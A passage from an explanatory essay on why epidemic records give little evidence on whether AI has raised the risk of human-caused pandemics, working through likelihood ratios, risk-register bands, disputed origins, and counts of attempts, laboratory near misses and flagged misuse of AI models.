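American guidance also relies on added risk. In the January 2025 draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to consider how much a model increases the risk of misuse beyond what is already possible. It lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The British government's *National Risk Register* (2025) sorts risks into five bands of likelihood, including 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5% and 5% to 25%. It assesses attacks over two years and other risks over five. Righetti points out that his AI scenario would move attacks by individuals into a more worrying category in a system like this. His figures support this, since his baseline of 0.15% a year is 0.3% over two years, while the 1.05% a year in his AI scenario is 2.1%, which is one band higher.

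The same addition would disappear in a combined entry for all pandemics. A natural risk of 2.5% a year is 12% over five years. Adding 0.9 points a year raises this to about 16%, which is still in the band from 5% to 25%. A register with broad bands can therefore reveal or hide the same added risk, depending on whether officials list human-caused epidemics separately. (These are worldwide probabilities, so they would only be a rough guide to the risk in Britain.)

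### What ten quiet years would show

If forecasters say the risk has risen from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, waiting to see whether there are more epidemics probably won't settle whether they are right.

But at either level of risk, the most likely outcome is ten years without a human-caused epidemic. The probability of that is 97% at the lower risk (0.997^10) and 86% at the higher one (0.985^10). The ratio of the two, 1.13, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a quiet decade favours the lower risk. Someone who started with a 50% chance that the risk had risen should still put it at 47% after ten quiet years.

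Each quiet year multiplies the ratio by about 1.012, so it would take 190 quiet years to reach a ratio of 10, which many people would regard as fairly strong evidence. The models would be obsolete long before then. Even the ten-year calculation relies on the optimistic assumption that the risk stays constant while companies replace their models every few months.

A confirmed human-caused epidemic would be far more informative. One is five times as likely in a given year if the annual risk is 1.5% rather than 0.3%, and it would take about 133 years without one to offset that evidence. But even at the higher risk, the average wait for such an epidemic is 67 years. Waiting for proof would probably mean decades without an answer, and the proof would be an epidemic that killed at least 100,000 people.

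The yearly count of epidemic events varies too much to reveal an extra 0.012 events a year. If events occur independently, a count that averages 200 varies by about 14 (the square root of 200) from chance alone, so anything from 172 to 228 would be unremarkable. Detecting the increase would take more than five million years. The real variation is larger because outbreaks cluster and WHO changes what it records.

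Given these results, a company can't cite several years without an AI-assisted epidemic as evidence that its safeguards work or that the experts were too pessimistic, and its critics can't cite a bad year in WHO's records as evidence that they were right.

### What would a pandemic of disputed origin show?

The calculation for an actual epidemic assumed that investigators could tell how it began. They still disagree about how COVID-19 began and how the 1977 influenza virus got out.

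When the origin is uncertain, the evidence weakens in proportion. If *q* is the probability that people caused the epidemic, worked out on the assumption that the risk is still 0.3%, the likelihood ratio in favour of a rise is

1 + 4 × *q*

If the origin is certainly human, the ratio is the full 5. It falls to 3 if the chance of a human origin is 50%, and to 1.4 if the chance is 10%. If investigators could never establish the origin of any pandemic, forecasters could use only the total number of pandemics, and would need about 900 years on average to tell a total rate of 3.7% a year from one of 2.5%.

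A worse problem is that people's views about AI would affect their views about the pandemic's origin. Suppose the natural risk is 2.5% a year, and the genetic and medical evidence is 8.3 times as likely if people caused the pandemic as if it came from an animal virus. An investigator who thinks the human-caused risk is 0.3% a year would put the chance of a human origin at 50%. A colleague who thinks that risk has already risen to 1.5% would put the chance at 83%, given the same evidence.

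Neither investigator has made a mistake. But if the second cites the 83% as evidence that AI has raised the risk, the argument is circular, because the 83% is partly based on the belief that AI had raised the risk. Investigators could avoid this by publishing how strongly the physical evidence favours each origin and letting readers combine it with their own starting estimates.

Even a confirmed human origin would not prove that AI was involved. At a risk of 1.5%, AI accounts for 1.2 percentage points, or four-fifths of human-caused epidemics, and the remaining fifth would have happened without AI. Direct evidence could settle a case, for instance if a company found the attacker's conversations with its model. An attacker who ran a downloaded model on a private computer might leave no such record, so the absence of one would be weak evidence that AI played no part.

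### Which earlier signs could be counted?

Engineers who study rare disasters look for more frequent events that come before them. An airline can count engine faults to learn that its maintenance has got worse, without waiting for crashes.

For attacks, the equivalent is attempts. Righetti divides potential attackers into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science graduates and 200 million others. If his estimates of the share who try applied to everyone in these groups, including the great majority who lack the skill, there would be about 2.6 attempts a year in the baseline and 5.2 in his AI scenario. If attempts did rise that much, forecasters with a complete record of them could expect ten-to-one evidence of the increase after a little over two years, compared with about 190 years for epidemics. If they learned of only one attempt in ten, they would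 need about 23 years.

No one can compile a complete record of attempts, because many plots stay secret. A count of attempts would also miss part of the risk added by AI. The number doubles in this calculation only because Righetti assumes that AI makes more people willing to try. If AI instead made the same people more capable, the number of attempts would stay the same, but more of them would come close to succeeding. A useful record would therefore have to include how far each attempt got and whether AI had helped. Agencies could report this information as yearly totals without describing any plot.

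For accidents, at least one country already has records of near misses. Canadian laboratories report about 52 confirmed exposures a year, and the count typically varies by about seven through chance alone. If careless use of AI raised it by half, the rise would probably be visible within a year, sooner than in any other kind of record discussed here. But these records cover a small share of the world's laboratories, and officials would still have to find out whether AI was the cause.

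AI companies hold a third set of records, on people who try to misuse their models. Google considers past incidents when it decides how strong its safeguards must be, and will accept weaker ones if the data suggest that few people attempt misuse. This is reasonable if the data cover attempts, but the absence of epidemics or successful attacks shows almost nothing, for the reasons given above.

Counts of attempted misuse, like counts of outbreaks, rise when detection improves. They also rise with the number of users. If a company flags 100 accounts one year and 150 the next, but has twice as many users, the rate per user has fallen by a quarter. To show whether misuse is becoming more common, companies would have to publish the number of users along with the number of flagged accounts, and test new detection software against the old, as WHO could do with its own.

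It would also help to decide now what counts as an attempt or a near miss. The teams in the 2022 forecasting tournament disagreed about this even without a recent emergency. After a frightening case, supporters of stricter rules would have good reason to prefer a broad definition, and opponents a narrow one.
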